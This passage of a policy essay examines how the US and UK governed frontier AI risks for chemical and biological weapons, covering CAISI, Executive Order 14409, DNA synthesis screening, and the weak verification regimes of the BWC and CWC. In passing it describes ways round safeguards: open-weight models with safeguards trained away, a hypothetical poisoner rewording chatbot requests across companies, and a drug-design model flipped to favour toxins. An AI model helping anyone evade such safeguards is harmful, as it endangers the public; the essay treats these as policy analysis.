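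CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed from this plan. According to NIST, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". The announcement also gave a reason absent from the 2023 commitments, which was to keep the government informed about how the United States stood in international AI competition. It referred only to national security risks and did not name biology or chemistry, although CAISI's instructions already covered both.

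The White House does not seem to have welcomed the publicity. CAISI was ordered to take the announcement down soon after posting it, while officials were still working on a new executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening attributes the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the rest is about defending government networks against hackers. Section 3, on frontier models, differs from Biden's order in almost every respect.

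| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, for the duty to report | The president's general authority, with no specific statute for Section 3 |
| What brings a model within it | Computing power used in training, with a lower threshold for biological data | Performance on classified tests of cyber capability |
| What the developer does | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government early access for up to 30 days |
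| Agencies in charge | Commerce | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of the definition of a covered model | Not mentioned |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and the text disclaims any mandatory licensing |

A company developing a model can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The agencies test the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it has crossed a classified threshold. If it has, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

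The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, and the public might not get the model until some time later. Some press accounts, including the one in Axios, instead described the 30 days as a preview before public release. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer a week and still comply. It could also decline to take part.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert is placed to catch a mistake.

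Section 3 gave the agencies until 1 August to design the framework, and they met the deadline. A White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of hacking capabilities, but gave no details of the measures or how results would be reported (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), although it is unclassified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

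It is therefore impossible to confirm from the framework's text whether it covers biology, but the public evidence suggests that it does not. The order calls only for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the official who described the result to Reuters mentioned only hacking. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, responded to the order by urging the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover. They probably would not have needed to urge this if the order had already included those capabilities. The agencies could have added biology themselves, but no official has said that they did.

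The narrower scope has a plausible practical reason, though the order does not state it. With a few weeks' notice of a model that finds software flaws, a bank can repair its systems before criminals get the same model, but a hospital could do much less to prepare for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The omission probably matters less for chatbots than for biological design tools. A general-purpose model good enough at hacking to interest the NSA is likely to come from a company that already has an agreement with CAISI, which can test the model's biological capabilities separately. A design tool trained on protein sequences cannot hack, so it would never reach the NSA's threshold. Under the 2023 order, its developer might have had to file a report. The 2026 order gives CAISI itself no role, although its parent agency, NIST, takes part in the consultations. Axios quoted Ilona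 Cohen, a lawyer who had served in the Obama administration, as saying that people would ask whether the government was reducing CAISI's role or simply redefining it.

Besides using voluntary access, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Although the administration rejected a licensing system, it was willing to intervene in an individual case over hacking.

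Washington returned to voluntary promises in September 2026, after AI models had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for stronger internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump explained leaving the work to the companies by saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He added that the models were very complex, and that the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department would catch people who misused them. His first claim is hard to square with CAISI's record, since government testers had by then been examining these models for two years. The Council on Foreign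 Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* called the safeguards sensible but noted that nothing compels a company to adopt them.

Biology received more attention in the administration's research policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes guidance that ends federal funding for certain hazardous experiments and sets up an interagency group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The guidance does not ban the use of AI in such work. By August, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported a revival of federal biosecurity work, years after the administration had cut the departments responsible for it.

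### Britain: a testing institute and a promised bill

Britain began by building a team of testers. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The taskforce had no legal power to demand access to companies' models, but in June Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes.

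Sunak explained the policy in a speech on 26 October 2023, and few other officials in either country have set out their reasons so fully. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that terrorist groups could exploit it. He favoured government testing because he did not think companies should be left "marking their own homework", partly because only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he put off legislation, saying he did not want to rush into regulation and asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

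A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It said that frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems" but created no legal duties. It did not mention the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which, according to its founding document, was not a regulator.

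At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below the thresholds. Companies published much of the system of capability thresholds they now use under these commitments, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published versions in 2023.

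The second text was a ministerial statement that both Britain and the United States joined. It said that a model might pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It also noted the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. The two governments therefore did connect the new risk with the old treaties, but they treated the treaties as existing law that everyone should respect and proposed no new work under them. Officials in 2024 plainly had the conventions in mind, so their choice is harder to explain as an oversight.

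Britain seemed closer than the United States to passing a law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 general election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in its first legislative programme. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The government had not introduced the bill by early December 2026.

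In February 2025 the British government renamed the institute instead. The new AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The new name was closer to the language that Washington would use for CAISI four months later, but the institute's work on weapons became more prominent.

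Prime Minister Andy Burnham then put international agreement ahead of a British law. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that such principles were to come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Burnham's proposal concerns AI in general and would not add to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

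The two countries ended the period with similar testing agreements but rather different policies. Washington imposed a legal duty on developers, withdrew it, and then set up a new process focused on hacking. London repeatedly said it would impose a duty but never did, and it kept chemical and biological weapons near the top of its institute's agenda under three prime ministers. It also used summits to get companies and other governments to sign common texts, whereas Washington dealt mainly with American companies after January 2025.

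Their stated reasons differ too. Sunak cited the government's limited understanding of AI, and Kyle later spoke of growth. Trump's officials objected to burdens on innovation, and Trump said the models were too complex for outsiders. These are reasons for not regulating AI companies, and they apply to domestic law at least as much as to a treaty. None of them concerns the BWC's lack of verification.

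### Screening orders for DNA

The main control outside the AI companies is the screening of orders by firms that make synthetic DNA. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier and receive the physical molecule by post, or print short pieces on a benchtop machine. Someone trying to build a virus from a sequence on a computer would need the DNA or the machine, whatever model had helped with the design. The supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, screening can stop a person who has downloaded an open-weight model and trained its safeguards away.

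Nucleic acid screening is much older than the concern about chatbots. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations took the first steps against misuse after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Executive Order 14110 asked the White House science office for a screening framework, on the ground that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse.

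The office published the framework in April 2024. The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that, as a condition of federal funding, researchers with life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

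Trump's repeal of the AI order removed the framework's original basis, and in May 2025 a separate order on biological research told agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed that deadline by fifteen months. In the meantime, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the science office to ask whether it planned tighter rules and what further authority, if any, it needed from Congress.

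The replacement came on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. These suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and their software.

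An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is much closer to regulation than anything the same administration asked of AI developers. The government writes the standard, tests whether suppliers meet it and punishes those who buy elsewhere. So a general aversion to binding rules cannot explain why the administration treated AI companies more lightly. Leverage may explain part of the difference. A university depends on federal grants, so the White House can attach conditions to them without a new law, while a frontier developer gets most of its money from private investors and customers.

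Because the policy works through federal funding, a private laboratory that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. Closing the gap would take an act of Congress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, asked for one in an open letter, as described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A universal rule would stop less careful rivals from undercutting the DNA companies, and it would give the AI companies a second barrier, paid for by another industry, when their own safeguards fail.

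Some former officials want screening and model safeguards handled as parts of a single system of prevention, alongside controls on biological data and specialised AI tools (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, 2026). Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, was Biden's homeland security adviser when the 2023 order took effect.

Britain published its own screening guidance in October 2024. It asked suppliers and their customers to carry out similar checks, but it was voluntary and had no equivalent of the American funding penalties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American policy with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that the American policy could be adopted globally through economic incentives "rather than multilateral diplomacy". Foreign suppliers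 would have to meet American standards to sell to American buyers, and many might then apply those standards to all their customers.

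## A biological weapons treaty without verification

When the United States and Britain began working on AI and biological weapons in 2023, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, no standing scientific body and only a handful of staff. The two governments may have turned to AI companies because the treaty offered them so little to work with. That explanation is plausible, but the United States had helped to keep the treaty weak, and the treaty still obliges its members to enforce the ban at home.

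### What the treaty lacks

The BWC does not require its members to declare anything. In 1986 they agreed to send one another yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, about relevant laboratories and activities. In 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that a record 117 of the 189 members had sent in their 2025 returns by early December. Members still disagree about whether they have to take part. The forms date from 2011, more than a decade before AI chatbots became a concern, and the returns contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying.

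Member states review new science mainly at conferences held every five years. They have no permanent panel to tell them what a development such as AI means for the treaty. In August 2025 delegates discussed how to choose the members of such a panel. Under the CWC a senior official makes the choice, but the BWC has no equivalent official, so the chairman suggested that whoever presides over the five-yearly conference should do it.

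A small Implementation Support Unit within the UN handles the treaty's daily business. The 2022 review conference added one post to the unit. In August 2025 the unit estimated that a new working group that met 20 days a year would cost about $600,000. CBW Events put that at roughly 30 percent of the treaty's annual budget, which implies a total of about $2 million.

Decisions require consensus, so one government can block almost any proposal. Some members also insist that only the review conference, held every five years, can make decisions, even though the same states meet every year.

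For AI policy, the treaty's lack of a scientific body probably mattered more than its lack of inspectors. Inspectors visiting laboratories would not learn what a chatbot tells a student, but a standing scientific panel could have assessed the evidence on uplift and advised all the members on which model abilities to worry about. The US and UK AI institutes took on much of that work from 2023, but they answered to their own governments.

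### Why biology is hard to inspect

The BWC bans biological agents according to their purpose. Members may hold them only in types and quantities justified by a peaceful purpose, such as making a vaccine or protecting against disease. This wording covers organisms that nobody had made or imagined in the 1970s, including any that an AI model might design. But it means inspectors must judge what people intend to do with their equipment. The same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which a laboratory is working towards. For this reason, some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

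Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the quantity of a material that enters a plant with the quantity that leaves, and try to trace any that is missing. This method works badly in biology because organisms reproduce and die. A population of microbes that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours, so inspectors who knew exactly what a laboratory held on Monday would still know little about what it could have by Wednesday.

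The number of places to inspect makes things worse. Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories and plants that could be relevant, and one of them is secretly working on a weapon. If inspectors visited every site and correctly cleared 99 percent of the innocent ones, they would still wrongly suspect about 100. They would then have to find the guilty site among all those false alarms, and each false alarm could damage a company or start a diplomatic quarrel. (The numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.)

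People who think verification is feasible usually want to combine many kinds of evidence. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes looking for signs of weapons work in disease patterns, the environment, intelligence and medical infrastructure. The proposal does not rely only on lists of dangerous pathogens, because new technology could make an apparently harmless organism deadly. It also builds on reports that governments already make, including those under Resolution 1540.

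Supporters and sceptics disagree partly because they hold verification to different standards. Proving that a state has no weapons programme may well be impossible, but making cheating riskier and giving other governments better grounds for suspicion looks much more achievable. CBW Events points out that doubling what members spend on verification would not double their confidence. Governments therefore also have to decide how much is enough, and they have never agreed on an answer.

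### From VEREX to a draft protocol

In September 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, later known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 measures. Some, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications, could be done from a distance. Others, such as interviewing staff, taking samples or installing instruments, required access to a site.

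VEREX's *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification Measures* (1993) concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was breaking the treaty. Measures sometimes worked better in combination, such as when inspectors could interview staff, examine equipment, audit records and take samples on the same visit, but combining them could also compound their weaknesses. The experts agreed that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. They did not find that any combination would reliably detect violations, and their mandate did not include proposing a combination.

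They also discussed two trial inspections, one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant and one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This was useful evidence on a point that later became contentious, but it came from only two sites, both with cooperative hosts. Such trials cannot show whether inspectors would find something a hostile government was hiding.

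A majority of members then called a special conference, which in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate, reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that would be reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible, and would cover all relevant facilities and activities. These aims conflict in biology because covering every relevant facility and activity is expensive and unintrusive inspections reveal little.

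Negotiations began in 1995. By 2001 the working draft ran to 343 pages, much of it in brackets to mark disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a commentary on the talks, describes the compromise's central element as an international system of declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have run it.

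### Why Washington said no

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The State Department's information service, USINFO, published his full reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's main objection was that the system would not work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. He called this "twice-removed randomness". Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country had 10,000 relevant sites and declared 200, of which inspectors visited 20 a year. The chance that a visit would reach any particular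 site, if the selection really were random, would be

$$\frac{200}{10{,}000}\times\frac{20}{200}=0.002,$$

or one in 500. A government with something to hide would do better than that by leaving the site off its list. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biological industries, which he thought the least likely to cheat.

He did not think tougher inspections would solve the problem. American officials had considered the most intrusive system physically possible and concluded that it would still not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

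Mahley also objected that visits could expose secrets of the American programme for defending against biological attack, which he said was the most extensive that any participant had described. Visits could also reveal companies' production methods, and rivals could make false accusations that a firm could refute only by revealing more. Some delegations wanted the deal to abolish existing export controls, which Washington flatly refused to do. The text also did not meet conditions that he said the Senate would require for ratification.

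The statement describes the inspections as both too weak to find weapons and too intrusive for companies. Both claims can be true, because a visit could reveal the layout of a production line without revealing what its owners planned to do with it. The trial inspections give more reason to doubt the statement, because three governments had found that they could protect commercial secrets. Mahley replied that the draft's safeguards for such information were insufficient.

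At a press conference the same day, he denied that pharmaceutical companies had lobbied the administration into rejecting the whole protocol. According to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he also acknowledged that investigations of particularly suspicious sites, one of the protocol's main tools, might have some value, though not within this draft.

In *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Mahley (2001) presented the administration's position to a House subcommittee two weeks before the Geneva speech. Another witness, Leonard, disagreed with the administration. He told the subcommittee that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the United States safer. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Matt Robson, called the American decision a serious setback (Scoop, *US biological weapons stand a serious setback*, 2001).

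The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal halted its work. The talks might have failed anyway. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages, later recalled that members were still far apart on many fundamental issues. Members held no detailed discussion of verification for more than 20 years afterwards.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 a review conference put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the convention. The group had 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to support cooperation on peaceful biology. Many developing countries care more about the cooperation mechanism than the science one, and the two became so closely linked that neither was likely to pass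 without the other.

By late 2024 many members wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms. Russia blocked the plan by arguing that the group's mandate did not allow it. The United States, which by then supported creating the scientific body that the treaty lacked, joined 38 other states in a paper arguing that the mandate did allow it.

Progress on verification was modest. The main proposal was to create another working group, which would spend 20 days a year considering possible measures, including legally binding ones. Delegates said in December 2025 that a new organisation would be at least a decade away even if they began negotiating a binding instrument at once.

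### An AI system to police the treaty

President Trump promised an AI verification system during these talks, in a speech to the UN in September 2025. He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the subject. He said he was concerned about the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on "reckless experiments overseas", and about continuing research on man-made pathogens, but he did not mention the risk that a chatbot could help a terrorist.

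Several governments and specialists treated the speech as an opportunity. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel. Fluegel urged the treaty's members to use the attention, even though AI could not solve the verification problem by itself. In the UN disarmament committee, the United States invited other countries to join the project, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, in the review of the year by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

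The United States never provided the details, and it submitted no paper on the idea to the working group's December session. According to The Trench, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly returns, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

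CBW Events points out that governments using a real system would have to trust a model's conclusions without being able to see how it reached them, and that a shared model trained on classified information might leak that information. More data would not necessarily help with the older problem of judging intent, since a vaccine programme and a weapons programme can leave similar traces.

The speech signaled that Washington had become more willing to talk about verification, but it did not mean that Washington had accepted binding inspections. When the working group met in August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026).

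### Deadlock, then a late rush

The working group was meant to finish its report at its session of 8 to 12 December 2025. Meyer, by then its chairman, led delegates through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. By Friday evening they had only reached page 21 and had agreed on about half the text. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. Guthrie, who was watching from the room, could not tell whether it wanted a better report or was trying to use up the time. Iran kept reopening points on which it had no support. The annual meeting of all members opened the following Monday and closed the same day, after Russia objected for the third year running to how observers would take part.

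Delegates reached agreement faster in 2026. During the February session, the share of text they had accepted, formally or provisionally, rose from about 60 to 75 percent, although they still disagreed on whether all verification measures had to be legally binding (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). By the end of the August session, the share had reached 93.5 percent.

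That figure overstates how close the group was to success. It includes wording that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and on the first day of the August session some of them refused to confirm such wording formally. It also gives easy and hard paragraphs equal weight. The nearly complete passage on verification concerned what a future group might discuss, so full agreement on it would not have authorized any inspections.

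As the August session closed, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that some delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

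The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The delegates had until 11 December to agree on a report, and its recommendations would then need approval from the 2027 review conference.

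### Britain's position

Britain's record on verification differs from America's. Britain ran one of the early trial inspections, and in the 1990s a British diplomat, Stephen Pattison, led the negotiations on compliance measures, according to a procedural report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1996). In August 2023 Britain sent the new working group a paper on how a science review process should work. It submitted another paper, on confidence in compliance, that November, according to a catalogue kept by CBW Events.

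Britain has recently been more careful about committing itself. In an October 2025 statement to the UN, the United Kingdom (2025) welcomed Trump's remarks, agreed that it was time for an international effort to enforce the treaty, and said it supported strengthening the convention. It did not repeat his call for an AI verification system or ask for any other kind.

The dates of the 2023 papers suggest that Britain had not given up on the BWC. The government was proposing a scientific body for the treaty in the same months that it was building its AI taskforce and preparing the Bletchley summit. It did not connect the two policies, at least in the summit declaration. This may be because different officials handled disarmament and AI, though no minister has said so.

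### How much the weak treaty explains

An official who wanted international action on AI and biology in 2023 had good practical reasons to look outside the treaty. Its members had only just agreed to discuss a scientific body, any member could block it, and they might not be able to adopt it before 2027. But the officials who announced the AI policies did not cite these obstacles, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the obstacles influenced them.

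Critics can fairly object that Washington was working around a weakness it had helped to create. The usual defence is that biological verification might have failed no matter who supported it. That is a serious argument about inspections, because there were many sites to cover and intent is hard to judge. It is less persuasive about the permanent organisation the protocol would have created, with its own staff and compulsory declarations. Members could have taken new scientific problems to that organisation even if its inspectors never found a violation.

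The United States bears less of the blame for the years when the AI policies took shape. From 2022 it supported the science mechanism, while Russia and Iran did most to delay the package. Whoever was responsible, officials in 2023 had to work with a treaty that had no verification.

A stronger objection is that verification would not have done the AI companies' job. It checks governments, whereas the new policies were largely about private individuals using commercial software. Inspections under the BWC might have made governments more confident about one another's laboratories, but they would not have covered chatbots. The CWC already had inspectors, and the two governments did not bring the AI problem to it either.

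The BWC also did not prevent either government from regulating AI developers at home. Its Article IV, which requires members to stop violations on their own territory, could have supported binding rules. Mahley pointed to that duty in 2001, when he told reporters that members had to punish anyone who worked on biological weapons in their territory, with or without a protocol.

In August 2025 the United States was still stressing national enforcement, and it joined India in a paper urging members to strengthen their national laws and controls. Introducing the paper, India (2025) said that scientific advances were lowering the barriers to misuse and that terrorists might have greater access to biological knowledge and tools than ever. A government that acted on this belief could have inspected its own companies without foreign inspectors.

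Article IV of the BWC lets each state decide which measures are necessary, so it does not require a law on AI developers. A government could reasonably argue that its existing laws against making weapons were enough. The treaty's weakness therefore helps explain why the United States and Britain did not seek an international solution in Geneva, but it does much less to explain why they left developers' safeguards mostly voluntary at home.

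## Chemical weapons: a treaty with inspectors was not used either

In July 2023, the month seven AI companies made their promises to the White House, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. This completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, oversaw the work. Two months earlier, in *UK National Statement to the Fifth Review Conference*, Roper (2023) had told the treaty's other members on Britain's behalf that the OPCW "remains able to respond to the threat posed by chemical weapons".

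The United States and Britain also relied on AI developers to guard against chemical weapons, even though the chemical treaty, unlike the biological one, has inspectors. This suggests that the lack of inspectors was not their only reason for keeping AI out of the biological treaty. The comparison needs care, because OPCW inspectors look for chemicals and the plants that make them, not for answers from a chatbot.

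### What the CWC controls

The treaty's broadest rule depends on purpose, as the biological treaty's does. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

The rule extends to toxins that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as epibatidine. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments concluded that epibatidine had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. The OPCW's Director-General confirmed that the treaty covers the toxin, and Rampling thanked him on Britain's behalf in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

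Routine inspections depend much more on the lists. The three lists, called schedules, range from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set quantities report to their government, which declares the sites to the OPCW. Plants that make large amounts of many other organic chemicals must report too. Inspectors visit a selection of sites and check that each plant's activities match its declaration. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in 2027, or about one per working day worldwide.

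The treaty's lists of chemicals can be out of date. When Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it was not on any of the lists. Members added that family of chemicals the following year.

The CWC also requires every member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its own citizens anywhere, to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Britain has had such a law since 1996 and the United States since 1998. Someone who made a poison as a weapon with a chatbot's help would be committing a serious crime in either country, and so would anyone who knowingly helped. But prosecutors would struggle to use these laws against a company that did not know what its model had told a customer, and the laws do not require developers to test models or train them to refuse.

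### Following one request

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry decides to poison people and asks a chatbot how to make something toxic enough. He works alone in an ordinary building.

| What he does | What the AI company could notice | What an OPCW inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the chatbot | The request, within seconds, in time to block the answer | Nothing |
| Rewords the question over several weeks | A pattern in his account, unless he spreads his questions over several companies | Nothing |
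| Buys ingredients | Nothing, unless he asks the chatbot about it | Nothing at the time; at most, a listed chemical in a declared plant's figures the following year |
| Tries to make the chemical | His questions about what went wrong | Nothing, because nobody has declared his building |
| Uses it | His past conversations, if the company kept them | Samples from the scene, if the government asks for help |

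The treaty relies on police, customs officers and chemical suppliers, working under the national laws it requires, to stop people like this man, so the inspectors are not failing at their job here. A supplier who reports a strange order might well stop him after a chatbot has failed to. A surprise inspection would be of little use, because another government would first have to suspect his country and request one. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

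The company loses its advantage if the man runs an open-weight model or a free chemistry program on his own computer. Neither the company nor the inspector then learns anything until he needs materials.

He might not even need to handle the materials. A cloud laboratory is an automated facility that carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A study by the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations running them. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of its scientific advisers warned that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might give "only a partial picture" if someone combined a cloud laboratory with an AI tool that plans how to make a molecule. The group also noted that AI could find ways of making known weapons from ingredients that are not on any schedule. In both cases, the best way to catch the user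 is through the digital service he is using, with identity checks and records of what he orders.

Inspectors are much more useful against a government that needs plants, storage and munitions. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs were part of an arsenal that Bashar al-Assad's government never declared, although Syria joined the treaty in 2013. Even though the weapons were that large, inspectors could account for them only after his government fell and its successor cooperated.

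### 40,000 molecules in under six hours

Officials had a published warning about AI and chemistry well before they settled their policies. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* an experiment in which they deliberately misused their own software. A Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had prompted the exercise. Urbina worked at a small company whose model proposed new molecules as possible medicines. The model normally gave lower scores to molecules that were likely to be toxic, but for the experiment the researchers made it favour toxicity.

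In under six hours, on an ordinary computer, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and other known weapons, as well as thousands of molecules that appeared to be new. According to Chaudhry and Klein's policy paper for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most of the new compounds and their main ingredients were on no government's watch-list.

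Chaudhry and Klein also write that the software could "find 40,000 toxins", which goes further than the evidence. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. The list would contain 400 real poisons of the predicted strength if one prediction in a hundred was right, but only four if one in ten thousand was, and the experiment does not show which figure is closer. The model generated VX, which is a reason to take its predictions seriously, but a predicted molecule may be impossible to make or may break down before anyone can use it. The specialists who built the software also ran it, so the result does not show how much it would help a novice.

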